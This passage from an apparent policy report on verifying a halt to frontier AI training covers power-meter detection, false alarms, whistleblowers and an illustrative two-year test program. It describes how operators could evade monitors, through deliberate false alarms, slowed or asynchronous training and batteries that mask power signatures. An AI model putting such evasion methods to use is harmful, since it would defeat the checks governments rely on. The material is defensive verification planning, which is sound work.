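5. Within thirty days, the technical body reports whether the cause was a faulty tool, permitted work, undeclared but harmless work, or banned training.

This timetable requires inspectors who live near the site and can order a pause without asking their governments. States may find that hard to accept, but little computing time would be lost to pauses if the tool meets its false-alarm limit. With one false alarm a week across 1,000 clusters, pausing the affected cluster for six hours each time would lose about 0.004% of all computing time. With one false alarm per cluster per day, the same rule would keep about a quarter of the world's monitored chips idle at any moment, and governments would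 soon abandon it.

An operator might also trigger alarms on purpose, running unusual but harmless jobs every week to wear out the inspectors or persuade them to raise the threshold, and then start training. The technical body should therefore record each operator's undeclared work, and repeated cases should have consequences even if none involved training. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the suspension of market access, and wants the parties to define in advance what counts as a significant breach.

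### People as a second line of defense

A tool that meets the example claim could still miss one run in twenty, and it can't detect anything at unregistered sites. Amodo recommends combining technical schemes with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as one way to verify a developer's claims, and stresses that developers' own reports don't replace external oversight.

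Whistleblowers are useful partly because a disguise that hides training from a power meter doesn't hide it from the engineers who planned it or the staff who later use the model. If such people exposed half of all secret runs, whether or not the tool detects them, the share that escapes detection would fall from 5% to 2.5%. One half is a guess, and a state could reduce it by using a small, loyal team.

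An alarm is also more likely to be correct if it follows a tip. In the earlier example of one violator among 1,000 clusters, an alarm had a 9% chance of being correct. If a credible tip raises the chance that a particular cluster is training from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, an alarm there has an 84% chance of being correct. Inspectors could therefore use a more sensitive setting at that site for a few weeks and accept more false alarms.

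From the first day, inspectors need the right to follow up tips, including at unregistered sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The tools can improve later, but new inspection rights may be hard to negotiate during a dispute.

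### Changes that end an acceptance

An acceptance should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after two years, even if nothing seems to have changed. It should end immediately if the tool misses a positive control. Some changes should also end it early for the sites or tools they affect.

**New chips.** If a data center installed AMD or Huawei chips, its monitoring tool might never have been tested on them. The acceptance should lapse for the new chips only. They would stay off, or run under direct inspection, until the tool had passed on single servers and the smaller sizes of the ladder. To avoid delays, manufacturers could send samples to the test team some months before delivering the chips to customers.

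Kimpson and colleagues designed their tracker for synchronous training, in which all the chips finish a step together. An operator could slow the steps until the rhythm in the building's power falls below the tracker's range. That requires larger batches, which eventually make learning less efficient, and the verifier can respond by analyzing longer stretches of the recording. Asynchronous training is harder to counter, because groups of chips send their updates at different times and the building's power may have no common rhythm.

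The technical body should therefore test asynchronous training methods itself on small models. If one of them trains a 3-billion-weight model using less than twice the normal computation, building meters should lose their acceptance. Probes on single chips could keep theirs, because they rely on the optimizer update rather than on a rhythm that many chips share.

**New power equipment.** Kimpson and colleagues say that enough energy storage to flatten the load completely would erase any signature in the power, but their simulation doesn't include this case. Operators should report every new battery, filter or power supply between the chips and the meter. Inspectors can then run an artificial load with a known swing. If the swing at the meter is more than 20% smaller than during the acceptance test, the site's acceptance lapses until the verifier has moved the meter or adjusted and retested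 the tool. Repeating this check every month without notice would also expose unreported equipment.

### When the same ability takes less computation

A limit on FLOP is an indirect limit on ability, and it weakens as training methods improve. Recent data suggest that the pace of improvement can change suddenly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text before the reinforcement learning that turns them into finished products. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes these data for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

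The newer models may have used more computation, so the computation needed for a given ability may not also be falling seven times as fast. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a large reserve of computing power at once. But better methods probably account for a good part of the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who sees gains in compute efficiency as a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

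Prediction error also misses some of the progress, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same error after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of ability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

These data are a reason not to fix in advance a yearly rate for lowering a halt's compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as the MIRI agreement estimates, the threshold would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP after about two years to have the same effect. If it falls tenfold a year, the threshold would have to drop that far after one year. A halt might slow this progress, but Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that laboratories could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better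 ways to train.

A lower ban lets smaller groups of chips break it, as these figures for H100s at 40% utilization show:

| Ban starts at | Chips that reach it in 30 days | Time for 4,096 chips to reach it | Time for 4,096 chips to do a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 7 days | 17 hours |
| 3 × 10^23 | 290 | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 10^23 | 96 | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 10^22 | 10 | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |

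The last column gives the deadline for an alarm if the verifier wants to catch a run by the time it reaches a tenth of the banned size.

If the ban's threshold drops to 10^23 FLOP, the verifier has to retest the tool on groups of about 100 chips, and may need different meters. In the earlier estimate for a site with 100,000 chips, the training rhythm of 1,000 chips was about twice as strong as the inference noise on a meter for the whole site. The rhythm of 100 chips would be only a fifth as strong as the noise. Since noise from independent servers grows with the square root of their number, the verifier could restore the original ratio with meters that each cover about 1,000 chips. The site would then need 100 meters instead of one, and each could cause only a hundredth as many false alarms if the site's total is not to rise.

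If the ban were lowered from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, the rules around the tool would have to change too. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unregistered, would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks at the speed assumed in the draft. A five-minute exempted run on 100,000 chips would use 12% of the banned amount instead of 1%, and it would exceed a threshold of 10^22. Full-size tests will probably be easiest to negotiate in the first years of a halt.

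To decide when to lower the ban's threshold, the technical body could train small models every year with the best methods it knows and measure how much computation they need to reach a fixed prediction error and a fixed test score after reinforcement learning. If the computation needed has fallen to less than a third of what it was at the last acceptance, the parties should review the threshold and the tests together. Small models may not benefit from the same improvements as large ones, so this would be an early warning rather than a precise measurement.

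### A two-year program, as an illustration

The following program is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. It tests one building meter and its software, for use on clusters of 4,096 chips or more. The pass marks follow from the example claim.

| Months | Stage | Pass mark | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Agree on the claim, build the meters | Two meters on one cable agree within 2% | Redesign the meters |
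| 3–7 | Check the meter and software on single servers of each chip type | Power readings are accurate, and no alarm occurs in 100 hours of each permitted job | Leave out the chip type or the job |
| 5–12 | Ladder from 8 to 4,096 chips | Power swing is in the predicted range at every size, and the tool detects 59 of 59 runs at the largest | Move the meters closer to the chips and repeat |
| 6–10 | Sealed archive from unseen companies | At most one miss in 93 runs | Treat claims above 4,096 chips as predictions |
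| 8–14 | Hostile tests by three teams with full access | No team pushes detection below 95% | Repair the tool, then test again in months 16–22 |
| 8–20 | Permitted inference on 100 clusters | At most one false alarm in 33,000 cluster-days | Raise the threshold and repeat the detection tests |
| 22 | Twelve blind recordings on 100,000 chips | The tool labels all twelve correctly, and the swing is in the predicted range | Limit the links between groups of 4,096 chips |
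| 23–24 | Joint decision | Both governments sign | Chips stay off or under resident inspectors |

The single-server stage doesn't require the meter to detect training, because one server may barely show the rhythm that the software detects. The false-alarm stage is the longest because only 100 clusters have meters at that point, and they need about eleven months to collect 33,000 cluster-days of data.

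The hostile tests are the most likely cause of delay. The program allows time for one successful attack, followed by two months of repairs and another six months of testing with new teams. A second successful attack would push the decision past two years. Changing the tool also invalidates its earlier results, so a custodian should keep part of the recordings from every stage sealed. The custodian could then test the repaired tool on the sealed recordings within days.

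If the tool passes the ladder and the hostile tests by month 14, operators could restart inference on clusters of about 4,096 chips before the final decision, with inspectors on site until the false-alarm test is complete. After two years, partial acceptance seems more likely than full acceptance. It might cover two NVIDIA chip types and a short list of declared models, with inspectors still overseeing larger clusters and chips from other makers.

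### What existed in late 2026

Some of the equipment for the early stages already existed. Amodo runs Side Channel Cloud, a service that gives security researchers access to chips with measuring equipment attached. Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, recorded all his data there. Shared hardware makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test. Besides its pilot system for re-running declared work, Amodo works on power analysis, network taps and ways to confirm that an operator has erased a chip's memory.

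Lucid Computing, a startup, has put measuring equipment on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures, so a developer can't quietly drop a bad result. That makes this the closest existing match to the hostile stage of the program. The *AViD Workshop 2026* also lists RAND, a research organization, among those hiring engineers to build prototypes.

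The later stages had much less earlier work to build on. Kimpson and colleagues had tested their building-meter software only on simulated power data. There was no sealed archive of large training runs with fast power readings, and no US-Chinese team had carried out a blind trial. AI companies do own clusters of 4,096 chips, so testing at that scale mainly requires their permission, some meters and a few days of computing time.

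According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Each stage that testers complete before a halt would shorten the time data centers have to stay off.
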